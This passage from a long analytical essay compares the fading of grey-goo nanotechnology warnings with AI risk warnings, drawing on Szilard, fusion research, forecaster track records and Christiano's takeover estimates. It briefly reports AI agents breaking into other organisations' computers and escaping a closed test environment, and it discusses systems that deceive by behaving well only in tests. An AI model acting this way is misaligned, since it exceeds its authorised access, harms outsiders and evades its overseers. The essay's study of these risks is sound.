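Nobody could have used this difference to make a forecast in 2000. The Foresight Institute was 14 years old and held regular conferences, where even Smalley had spoken, while the Singularity Institute had only just opened. Anyone comparing the two sets of advocates would have expected the worry about nanotechnology to last longer.

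### Deep learning and the breakthrough chemists did not have

Most of AI's recent progress followed from one family of methods. After AlexNet, researchers could use much the same kind of training on speech, translation, games and eventually language, so success in one area was a reason to expect success in others. Results also tended to improve with more data and computing power.

Chemistry also had large breakthroughs. In 2006 Paul Rothemund published DNA origami, a way to fold a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape by adding short strands that pin it together. Protein design has advanced even faster. But a new shape of DNA or protein does not by itself help anyone place atoms with a rigid arm, and neither method had led to a programmable assembler by 2026.

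Explaining AI's success by its breakthrough is nearly circular, though, unless we also explain why the breakthrough came. Much of deep learning was old. Researchers popularised its main training procedure, backpropagation, in 1986, the same year that *Engines of Creation* appeared, and the cheque readers of the 1990s already used the type of network that AlexNet later made famous. AlexNet had far more pictures to learn from and far more computing power than they did. The breakthrough was therefore partly a delayed result of the falling price of computing, and so not a wholly separate cause.

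Some of Drexler's sympathisers find this history encouraging. Neural networks disappointed people for decades until the hardware was good enough, so perhaps molecular machinery will also work once some threshold is passed. That is possible, and the carbon structures built in Ottawa make it a little more believable. But neural networks already did small jobs reliably in the 1990s, and engineers could enlarge them by buying more computer hardware, which was getting cheaper. A second microscope lets a laboratory do twice as many experiments, but it does not make either microscope more accurate.

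By 2000 the main ingredients of deep learning had been published, but most AI researchers had turned to other methods. A reader could have known that neural networks worked better with more data. Nothing in the record showed that they would eventually write software or prove theorems.

### Szilard's missing element

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard also foresaw a dangerous technology by thinking about a process that doubles. In 1933 he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could release two more. An atom yields very little energy by everyday standards, so according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), a useful release would require the reaction to multiply by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which is at least 67 doublings.

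Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein went through the patent that Szilard filed in 1934 and found it "kind of a confused mess". Its main example used two steps:

1. A carbon atom absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and releases a single neutron.
2. A beryllium atom absorbs the single neutron and releases another pair.

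This chain would keep going but never grow, because each step would produce only one new particle. It also depended on neutron pairs, which nobody had detected. Szilard suggested that beryllium might instead release two separate neutrons, which would give him the doubling he wanted, but that reaction uses up energy. He mentioned uranium and thorium in an early draft as unstable elements that might sustain a chain, though he did not suspect that they could split, and he later removed the passage.

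Wellerstein concludes that physicists of 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the idea. By the same standard, Drexler's case in 1992 was far stronger, since *Nanosystems* contained designs and calculations for machines that broke no known physical law.

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms split when struck by neutrons. Physicists had been splitting them since 1934 without realising it. Ord reports that only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before this discovery. After fission became public in January 1939, three more people thought of it within about a week. Germany had a secret nuclear project by the end of April. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

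Szilard's forecast came true without a price curve or paying customers, because wartime governments funded the work. At its peak, the American programme employed about a thousandth of the country's population. The lack of a price curve or market therefore doesn't prove that a feared technology will never arrive, and the people who dismissed Drexler in the 2000s could not rule out that a discovery like Hahn's would prove them wrong.

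The case also suggests what advocates can do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, credits Szilard with persuading many physicists to keep sensitive results secret. The effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing his measurements of the neutrons released by fission. Szilard and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up does not appear to have caused the later rush to build a bomb. By Ord's account, the turning point came in 1941, when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why the Americans had ignored a British report on how to build a bomb. Oliphant's persistence and the calculations he was promoting both mattered a great deal.

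Szilard's forecast depended on a single fact about nature, fission, which a chemist could discover with apparatus that fitted on a table. Enormous engineering problems remained, but physicists could then list most of them. Drexler's assembler requires many separate reactions, parts and control systems to work together, so one discovery is less likely to settle whether it can be built. People also remember Szilard because he was right. Anyone choosing cases from the 1930s without knowing the outcomes would have to include many confident physicists who were waiting for a discovery that never came.

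### Fusion's long curve

Controlled fusion tests the idea that a measured trend is what makes a forecast trustworthy. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as the Sun does, and engineers have wanted to generate electricity from it since the 1950s. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a reactor would need. Its fuel must be hot enough and dense enough, and must keep its heat for long enough. Researchers often multiply the three quantities together:

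triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Fusion researchers measure the gain, Q, which is the energy released by fusion divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. At Q = 1, the two are equal. AI forecasters have never had a target this clear. Moravec had to guess how much computing a brain does, but Lawson could calculate his conditions from physics.

The triple product gave fusion researchers a curve much like Moravec's. According to *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021), it rose rapidly from the 1960s to the 1990s. *Progress Toward a Tokamak Fusion Reactor* (1992) reported "tremendous advances" in the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold hot fuel. An observer in 2000 who trusted measured trends would have had good reason to expect fusion power before intelligent machines.

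The advance then slowed. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, list the highest triple product in a tokamak as a result from 1996, and the highest gain as one from 1997. In 2023 the Joint European Torus in Britain released a record 69 megajoules in one experiment, but its gain was only 0.37. (The scientists were testing longer operation and had not designed the experiment to set a record for gain.)

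Lasers reached break-even first, in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California achieved a gain of 1.5 by firing lasers at a tiny fuel capsule. In April 2025 it achieved 4.13. These figures count only the laser light that reaches the target as input. The facility's lasers turn less than 1% of the electricity they draw into light, so even the best shot returned less than a twentieth of the electricity used. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) estimated that a practical power plant would probably need a gain of at least 100 with lasers or 20 with magnets.

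By August 2026 it was still the only machine in the world to have achieved net fusion energy, meaning a gain above 1. Shankland (2026) acknowledged this in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writing on behalf of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which hoped to build the second. The company said that its demonstration tokamak was about 80% complete. According to Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, experts still disagreed about when anyone could sell fusion power.

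Fusion shows that progress can stall even after it has followed a measured curve. The most useful contrast with computing is who paid for each improvement. Chip makers sold every generation of chips and used the income to develop the next. A fusion reactor with a gain of 0.37 has no electricity to sell, so for decades each improvement depended on a government agreeing to pay for a larger machine, and the curve flattened when governments hesitated.

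That explanation is incomplete, because fusion is also extremely hard. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important measures, along with a plant's economics and public acceptance. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower proven performance in the hope that they will be cheaper or easier to build. A trend in one quantity can look excellent while other problems remain unsolved. McCarthy believed roughly this about computing power and AI.

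The example of fusion power can test only whether a measured trend, or customers for partly successful versions, can help predict when a technology will arrive. It can't test forecasts of hazards, because nobody had predicted that fusion power would end the world.

### Why two cases can't separate six causes

AI and nanotechnology differ in all six respects, at least by 2026. Any one or more of these differences could have helped cause the different outcomes, which gives 63 possible explanations, and the two histories fit all of them. Learning how much the market mattered, for example, would require a technology that resembled AI in everything except having customers, and none is available.

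The differences also depend on one another. Demand for computers made computing cheaper, cheap computing helped produce deep learning, and deep learning gave safety researchers systems to study and advocates examples to cite. If computing had stopped getting cheaper in 1990, most of the other differences might have disappeared too, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the outcome each one caused.

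Dates can rule out some explanations that counting cases cannot. AlexNet and the research agendas for AI safety came years after American officials had dropped self-replicating machines from policy discussions, so they could not have influenced that decision, though they may well have drawn specialists away from nanotechnology later. The outside cases can also rule out some strong claims. Szilard's case shows that a dangerous technology does not need a commercial market, and fusion shows that a rising curve does not always lead to a product soon.

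These two cases do not show how often such exceptions occur. Both are famous, and knowing how they turned out makes certain features stand out. A critic in 2000 could have listed different features that favoured nanotechnology. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, Congress was about to fund a national programme with nanotechnology in its name, and AI had been disappointing its supporters for forty years.

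A careful observer in 2000 had good reason to expect AI before assemblers, if either came at all. Computers would keep improving because people would keep buying them, so AI researchers would get many more chances to succeed. Assemblers would need a patron willing to pay for decades of work with little to sell. These differences did not justify concluding that AI would succeed within thirty years or that weapons made in nanofactories would be harmless. The table shows how each difference looked at the time and how well it holds in the two outside cases.

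| Difference | Main weakness as an explanation | Could an observer have known in 2000? | Chain reaction, 1933–45 | Fusion power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI had a measured price curve; nanotechnology had a feasibility argument | Cheap computing might not have produced intelligence | The prices, yes; their importance was in dispute | No curve, but the bomb arrived | A clear curve, but no power plant by 2026 |
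| Partial AI could be sold; partial assemblers could not | Designed proteins also sold, but led elsewhere | Largely yes | No market; governments paid | Little to sell before a plant works |
| Useful AI may be dangerous; grey goo has no use | Applies to accidents, not to weapons | Yes, though few people noticed | Governments wanted the dangerous product | No comparable warning |
| Researchers could study AI safety on existing systems | The field began before it had suitable systems | No; nanotechnology had more safety research | No systems before fission | No comparable warning |
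| Founders and advocates favoured AI | Several changed their minds as AI improved | No; nanotechnology had the stronger organisation | Szilard had some influence; British calculations had more | No clear test |
| AI had deep learning; chemistry had no equivalent | Partly a result of cheaper computing | No | The discovery of fission was decisive | Gain above 1 in 2022, still far from a power plant |

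## Does the fate of grey goo count against warnings about AI?

A careful reader in 2000 could only partly have told the two warnings apart, so the failure of one may seem a reason to distrust the other. A sceptic could set out the argument like this:

1. The same people used the same method to warn about nanotechnology and about AI.
2. Their warning about nanotechnology failed.
3. When a method fails, people should put less trust in its other results and in those who use it.

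If so, the warning about AI deserves less weight. This reasoning is sensible, and people often judge stockbrokers the same way. The conclusion is also modest, because even a heavily discounted risk of human extinction could be worth worrying about.

Some sceptics see a failed precedent in the history of AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that many key innovations are still missing. He calls the hope that AI will program better AI a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and links to Good's paper. But the idea's age is weak evidence against it, because Good was describing what would happen once a machine could design machines well, and for most of the next sixty years no such machine existed.

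### One forecaster's record

Ben Garfinkel made a narrower version of the sceptic's argument in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were accepting this out of deference to him. Garfinkel argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time.

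One of Garfinkel's main examples was Yudkowsky's 1999 essay on nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought it relevant because Yudkowsky's belief about nanotechnology was so similar to his later belief about AI. Both times, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel also did not know of anywhere Yudkowsky had publicly taken such mistakes into account in later forecasts.

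Garfinkel admitted that he had picked out bad predictions and that it might be unfair to use something Yudkowsky wrote at about twenty. He gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something. He also did not conclude that AI was safe. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called "extremely high".

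He later accepted that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had done little to weigh the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's early insights and long study of the subject. He also wished he had explained how he chose his examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he had read old papers and mailing lists. But he stood by the nanotechnology example, because few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it.

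One critic compared using the 1999 essay to digging up somebody's school essays. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The critic added that he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism.

Disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a forecaster's record, though someone who has learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. The complaint about selection is harder to answer, because nobody can work out from a list of failures how often a forecaster is right. Garfinkel never claimed to have done so.

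The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach. He wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. He preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his ideas seriously. He thought that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice what they should be, that would rarely change which projects a donor should fund.

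Rohin Shah replied that the numbers can matter a great deal. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. At that figure, work to prevent a pandemic that ends humanity would be almost worthless, since it would matter only in the one case in 10,000 where AI had not already killed everyone. Shah's own figure was below 50%, which leaves such work with more than half its value. Ngo is right that a poor record is no reason to ignore somebody's ideas. But a donor dividing money between AI and pandemics also needs a probability, and Yudkowsky's record is a reason not to use his.

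### What exactly failed?

Drexler, Joy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about both nanotechnology and AI. Good and Hinton warned only about AI. Good wrote before any of the others, and Hinton became alarmed by systems that his own research had made possible. The methods also differed, since Drexler argued from physics and Moravec from the price of computing. Distrust of the people who worried about nanotechnology would therefore apply to only some of those who worry about AI.

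The nanotechnology warning combined three claims, and only the one about dates has proved wrong. Whether anyone can build an assembler is still an open question. The claim that the technology would do great harm has never been tested, because the technology did not arrive.

Drexler withdrew the accident scenario in 2004 because he preferred a factory design, not because any experiment had shown replicators to be harmless. The precedent should still worry anyone who relies on a vivid disaster scenario, because the scenario people found most frightening held up worst when specialists examined it, while the less vivid warning about weapons held up better.

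How much a failed forecast should cost a forecaster depends on how confident the forecaster was. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or overconfident. The forecaster is 90% sure that something will happen by a certain date. When careful forecasters say this, they are right nine times in ten, and overconfident ones are right half the time. If the date passes and nothing has happened, the chance that this forecaster is careful falls from 50% to

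(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

Suppose the forecaster had given only a 10% chance, and that when overconfident forecasters say 10%, the event happens 2% of the time. If the event doesn't happen, the chance that the forecaster is careful falls only from 50% to 48%.

Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, so the missed dates count heavily against his judgement at that time. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the years since then without a catastrophe barely count against that estimate.

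Any list of past warnings about extinction is also biased. If one had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so people who look back will find only warnings that failed. They can't learn much from such a list about how likely the next warning is to be right.

### The two parts of the risk

The chance of a disaster from a new technology is the product of two other chances:

P(disaster) = P(capability arrives) × P(disaster, if it arrives)

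If a technology has a 20% chance of arriving and a 25% chance of causing disaster once it does, the risk is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%. The table starts from these figures and changes one of them at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Capability arrives | Disaster, if it arrives | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate for AI | 0.2 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Assemblers fail to arrive, so the reader halves the chance that AI will | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
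| AI then improves a great deal | 0.8 | 0.25 | 20% |
| The reader also halves the chance of disaster, because the forecasters were overconfident | 0.8 | 0.125 | 10% |

The failure of nanotechnology is mainly evidence about whether the forecast AI capabilities will arrive. In 2005 a reader had little else to go on when judging whether futurists could predict what engineers would build. By 2026 anyone could observe AI's abilities directly, so the reputation of people who had made predictions about them decades earlier mattered much less.

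Those observations mostly favour the people who expected rapid progress. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three or four months since 2024, about twice as fast as the average since 2019. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters chosen for their past accuracy gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached it in July 2025. Williams also mentions a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. These are two selected examples, so they are open to the same complaint as Garfinkel's, but they do show that cautious forecasts can be wrong too.

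Nobody has built a superintelligence, so it is still not certain that one will arrive. AI may also be further from automating its own development than it looks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. In one of their tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

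The chance of disaster once the capability arrives is harder to estimate. Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so people have to rely on arguments and on the behaviour of weaker systems, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. The forecasters' overconfidence therefore still matters here. If Yudkowsky greatly overrated his case for a nanotechnology war, he may have made the same mistake about hostile AI.

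Halving the hazard for this reason, as in the last row of the table, still leaves the risk higher than at the start, because AI's progress has raised the other number so much. To bring the risk back to 5%, a reader would have to cut the hazard to about 6%, a quarter of the original estimate. The fate of grey goo alone can't justify that large a cut, since it was not a test of whether a feared technology would be harmful. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is small needs separate reasons to expect that people will keep very capable systems under control.

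### Will people stay in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer such reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider electricity and the internet normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society as those did, over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

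This slowness gives people time to notice faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and so ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception, in which a system behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, as an engineering problem, and they think AI can also help to detect it.

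The incidents of 2026 fit this argument only partly. OpenAI's agents revealed a fault while the damage was still limited, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents that breached Hugging Face got out of a closed test environment, so outsiders were harmed during the testing that was supposed to protect them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement could tell us whether it will happen. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects setting speculative risks aside. It also rejects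 the claims that AI will spread slowly and that control can work without alignment. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid because they did not know that the risk was zero, so the example also supports the reply.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the table above. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because we have no precise model of the process or set of similar past events to count. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's exact figure, but it also weakens the sceptic's argument from grey goo. If no past events resemble AI closely enough to supply a probability, then we can't work out how large the discount should be from one technology that never arrived.

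Their position has since become more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, from July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In a later note, he argued that even if AI did every well-defined research task, people would still do the work between tasks, and that this bottleneck helps keep them in control. He thought AI research with no people in the process could destroy that balance, and suggested regulating such research.

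### From 2050 to next year

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a wider range of opinion, from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey asked about AI that could beat nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in their own occupations, at no more than five times the cost. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did come, the median expert gave a 25% chance of its coming by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying each of these by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

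The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Three days before the survey closed, testers published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the experts (57.5%) also expected AI to have a good overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. An expert could expect this and still see a small chance of catastrophe, which the question did not measure.

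Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training AI from human judgements, is far more worried. In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue their own goals and run things as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought many people would probably die.

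Speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimated the capability and the danger separately. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30% chance that a superintelligence built in a hurry would take over.

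Christiano and the panel therefore disagree greatly about timing. He gives a higher chance of superintelligence by November 2027 than the median expert's figures imply for a less capable AI by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, in a year of rapid progress, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Much of the gap probably comes from different beliefs about whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

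Like the nanotechnologists, Christiano has named dates. If November 2027 comes without a superintelligence, that will count only slightly against him, because he thought this more likely than not. His three-year forecast is bolder. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the odds of a takeover near 50% if the laboratories take no proactive steps. If they carry on as before and people are still in charge at the end of 2029, his estimate of the danger should also be given less weight.

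## What does the comparison teach about foreseeing a technology's side effects?

The philosopher Will MacAskill used the name "Cause X" for a great moral problem that people have overlooked. In 2016 Kerry Vaughan, in *Three Heuristics for Finding Cause X*, suggested looking for it among the consequences of future technology. Vaughan named AI safety as a success of this approach and listed atomically precise manufacturing (APM), embryo selection and substitutes for animal products as other examples.

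This is a good way to find candidates, since it would have found both warnings, but it helps little in choosing between them. Vaughan listed APM a year after Open Philanthropy had given it low priority. In 2016, calling AI safety a success could only mean that people had found a neglected problem and started work on it, because nobody yet knew whether the work would prevent anything.

The heuristic also draws attention to very large effects. The first side effects people had to deal with were more ordinary, and the best-known forecasts contained little about them.

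### Nanotubes and companions

While Drexler and Smalley argued about machines nobody had built, companies were making carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. Some are long, thin and stiff, like asbestos fibres. Asbestos is dangerous because its fibres are thin enough to get deep into the lungs but too long for the lungs to clear. They can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, 30 to 40 years after someone breathes them in.

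In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested whether nanotubes had the same effect. They injected low doses into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles the one around the lungs (Yong, 2008, *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*). They tested two samples of long nanotubes, two of short ones, both long and short asbestos, and carbon black, a sooty carbon powder without fibres.

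The researchers then washed out each abdomen with salt water and examined the fluid. Long nanotubes and long asbestos both caused strong inflammation and granulomas, which are scar-like clumps of immune cells. White blood cells could not swallow fibres longer than themselves and kept releasing chemicals that cause inflammation. Short fibres had little effect, so the danger came from the fibres' shape rather than the carbon.

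The injections bypassed the lungs, so the experiment could not show whether people would inhale enough nanotubes to cause harm, or whether the fibres would travel from the lungs to the lining. It also did not establish that the inflammation would lead to cancer. Kenneth Donaldson, who led the work, saw the result as good news because manufacturers could choose short or curly nanotubes instead, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Carbon Nanotubes That Look Like Asbestos, Behave Like Asbestos*.

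Later experiments supported the warning for some nanotubes. *Comparative Gene Expression Analysis of Malignant Mesothelioma and Lung Adenocarcinomas* reports that one thick, needle-like variety, MWCNT-7, caused mesothelioma in laboratory animals and that the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed it as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Thinner ones seem safer. *Impact of carbon-based fibers morphologies on their carcinogenic potential* concludes from injections in rats that nanotubes with several walls probably stop behaving like asbestos below a diameter somewhere between 20 and 30 nanometres. Single-walled nanotubes also showed some potential to cause cancer, by a mechanism researchers don't yet understand.

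*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024) requires suppliers to label multi-walled carbon tubes as a cancer hazard when inhaled if they are at least 30 nanometres wide and 5 micrometres long. The rule began to apply on 1 May 2026, almost 18 years after the mouse study. Such delays arise partly because early research on a new material usually covers only short exposures, and evidence about long-term effects comes much later (Kanno, *Carcinogenicity assessment*, 2025).

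Yet scientists suspected the danger well before those 18 years had passed. Anthony Seaton, who took part in the mouse study, noted that the Royal Society had foreseen the result in a 2004 report that also found no evidence for self-replicating machines. Andrew Maynard, another of Poland's co-authors, complained that scientists had been raising the question for over a decade and that the US government's plan for research on nanotechnology risks still did not address it.

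The development of AI brought a similar surprise. Writers from Good to Bostrom discussed whether machines would obey people, replace them or kill them, but said very little about whether young people would use them as companions. In a Gallup study of 16 countries, 33% of people aged 15 to 22 had done so, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

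There was an early sign of this effect too. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The episode disturbed him enough that he wrote a book about what people should not hand over to computers.

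Asbestos and ELIZA were available for study long before the technologies they resembled became common. Someone trying to predict ordinary side effects would have learned more from them than from arguments about assemblers or superintelligence. Neither example would have helped predict grey goo, though, because nothing like an escaped assembler existed except living things.

### Easy to steer, hard to foresee

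Some side effects have no such precedent. In *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments* (1999), the philosopher Don Ihde argued that inventors can't foresee all the uses of their inventions, let alone the consequences. By his account, the typewriter began as an aid for people with poor sight and the telephone as a kind of hearing aid, but both soon transformed the office.

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described the problem this creates for governments. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He preferred technologies and decisions that people could easily correct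 if they proved mistaken.

X-rays fit the second half of his dilemma. Early images required exposures of up to 70 minutes, and by 1911 doctors had documented burns, cancers and deaths. People knew that lead blocked the rays, but shields for the technicians came slowly. Ihde retells a story about a 1920 dinner for radiologists where the hosts served chicken, which nearly all the guests were unable to cut because they had lost one or both hands. He therefore advised investigating the first signs of harm immediately and erring on the side of caution.

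Governments have often done better than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares his argument with about forty years of experience, finds that most of the successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. For example, regulators know what exhaust does to lungs even if the engine producing it is new and hard to understand. Regulators typically acted late, in the case of cars after millions of dirty ones were on the road, and then gradually caught up.

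Nanotubes belong in this group because doctors already understood asbestos. AI companions are harder to deal with because their effects depend on how people respond to them. The article lists risks of that kind among the difficult ones, along with newly discovered ways of doing harm and technologies with broad, poorly defined abilities. AI is also a good example of the last kind.

Dealing with side effects after they appear also depends on the damage being gradual and reversible, and the article acknowledges that its successes would not count as successes otherwise. Polluted air can recover once cars become cleaner, but a self-replicating machine that had spread across a continent would keep spreading after the government noticed its mistake. This is the best reason to think about replicators and superintelligence before anyone has built them, even though forecasts at that stage are poor.

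Fear of a technology can make it safer. Nuclear power frightened people in the 1970s, and engineers gave reactors several layers of protection partly because people recognised the need for control. About 35 people died soon after the Chernobyl accident, and experts projected about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. A warning can therefore look exaggerated afterwards because people acted on it. This explanation does not apply to the grey goo forecast, because nobody had built an assembler that could escape.

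### When "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that people were spending too much effort on such forecasts. He noticed that forecasters often began with a condition, such as "if molecular manufacturing is achievable within the next 20 to 50 years", and concluded that society must prepare for the technology's effects. They were treating a mere possibility as something that demanded action. Nordmann objected that people have limited attention for ethical questions and should not waste it on "incredible futures".

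He contrasted this with the response to global warming, in which people first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than debating the ethics of life in a world under water. He also warned against assuming that engineers can build anything physics allows, which is the gap in Drexler's feasibility argument.

Two years later, *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) added an explanation for the excessive speculation. Funders wanted work on the ethics of nanotechnology, and philosophers supplied it, drawn to dramatic cases such as devices that read thoughts. Their discussions then made those devices seem more plausible. Meanwhile, few ethicists were paying attention to the electrodes that doctors were already placing deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, which can also alter a patient's mood and personality. Nordmann and Rip wanted somebody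 to check the quality of technological promises, but they saw little incentive for anyone to do it.

The US plan that left out nanotubes fits their complaint, but it doesn't prove that futurists were to blame. Attention to one danger may even have drawn some attention to another, because scientists who wanted to get away from grey goo began to talk about the toxicity of small particles.

Nordmann mocked a workshop document that suggested paralysed patients might communicate with a computer at the speed of natural speech by 2020. The document noted that their rate had risen from 2 to 40 bits a minute in four years. In 2023 two American teams used brain implants to turn patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was wrong about the date, but Nordmann was also wrong to think that no existing trend led in that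 direction.

Nordmann's treatment of AI is a more serious problem for his argument. Bostrom had written that anyone who assumed there would be no human-level AI by 2050 was "making a big assumption". Nordmann compared this reasoning to a creationist's demand that biologists prove their theory with certainty, and said such machines remained "incredible". He was right that failing to rule something out does not make it likely. But a reader who followed his advice in 2007 would have dismissed AI along with molecular manufacturing, and by 2026 AI had reached human level on many tasks.

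Nordmann thought people could recognise a reasonable forecast by whether somebody was currently funding research based on it, which is a better test than incredulity. By that test, the warning about AI would have deserved attention by 2015, when OpenAI's founders announced that they meant to build human-level AI. Attention at that point would have left about a decade to prepare, but it would have come too late for the people who started the field.

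Rebecca Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, replied that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and would rule out some of the most important work in ethics. Waiting can also be a mistake even when a technology will probably never arrive. Let p be the chance that it does, and D the damage that people could prevent by acting now but not by acting later. Preparing now is worth its cost C if

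C < p × D

Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of arriving, and that preparing early would then save 10 million lives. The expected saving is 100,000 lives, which would justify a good deal of research. But if clear warning signs would give people time to save the same lives later, preparing early adds almost nothing, so D is close to zero and the research can wait.

This calculation answers Nordmann's argument only if someone can give a reason for the value of p. Otherwise anyone could justify any project by imagining a large enough disaster. The calculation also shows why Open Philanthropy's decision to wait on APM depended so heavily on its belief that warning signs would appear, and on somebody watching for them.

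### Advice from nanotechnology's own experience

Maynard later drew lessons for AI from his years of work on nanotechnology risks. In *Navigating advanced technology transitions*, a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, he and Sean Dudley recommended that AI developers work with social scientists, policymakers and the public from early on, as people in nanotechnology had tried to do.

Some of this is clearly right. Programmers have no special knowledge of friendship, and a psychologist who had read Weizenbaum might have asked about companionship before millions of people were using chatbots. But nanotechnology's record with this kind of consultation is mixed. By 2009 the field had its own ethics journal and more than 100 papers and reports on its social effects, many of them about distant prospects, while basic questions about nanotubes remained open. Consultation helps most when it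 leads to the relevant experiment. The advice also came late for chatbots, because about 100 million people a week were already using ChatGPT by November 2023.

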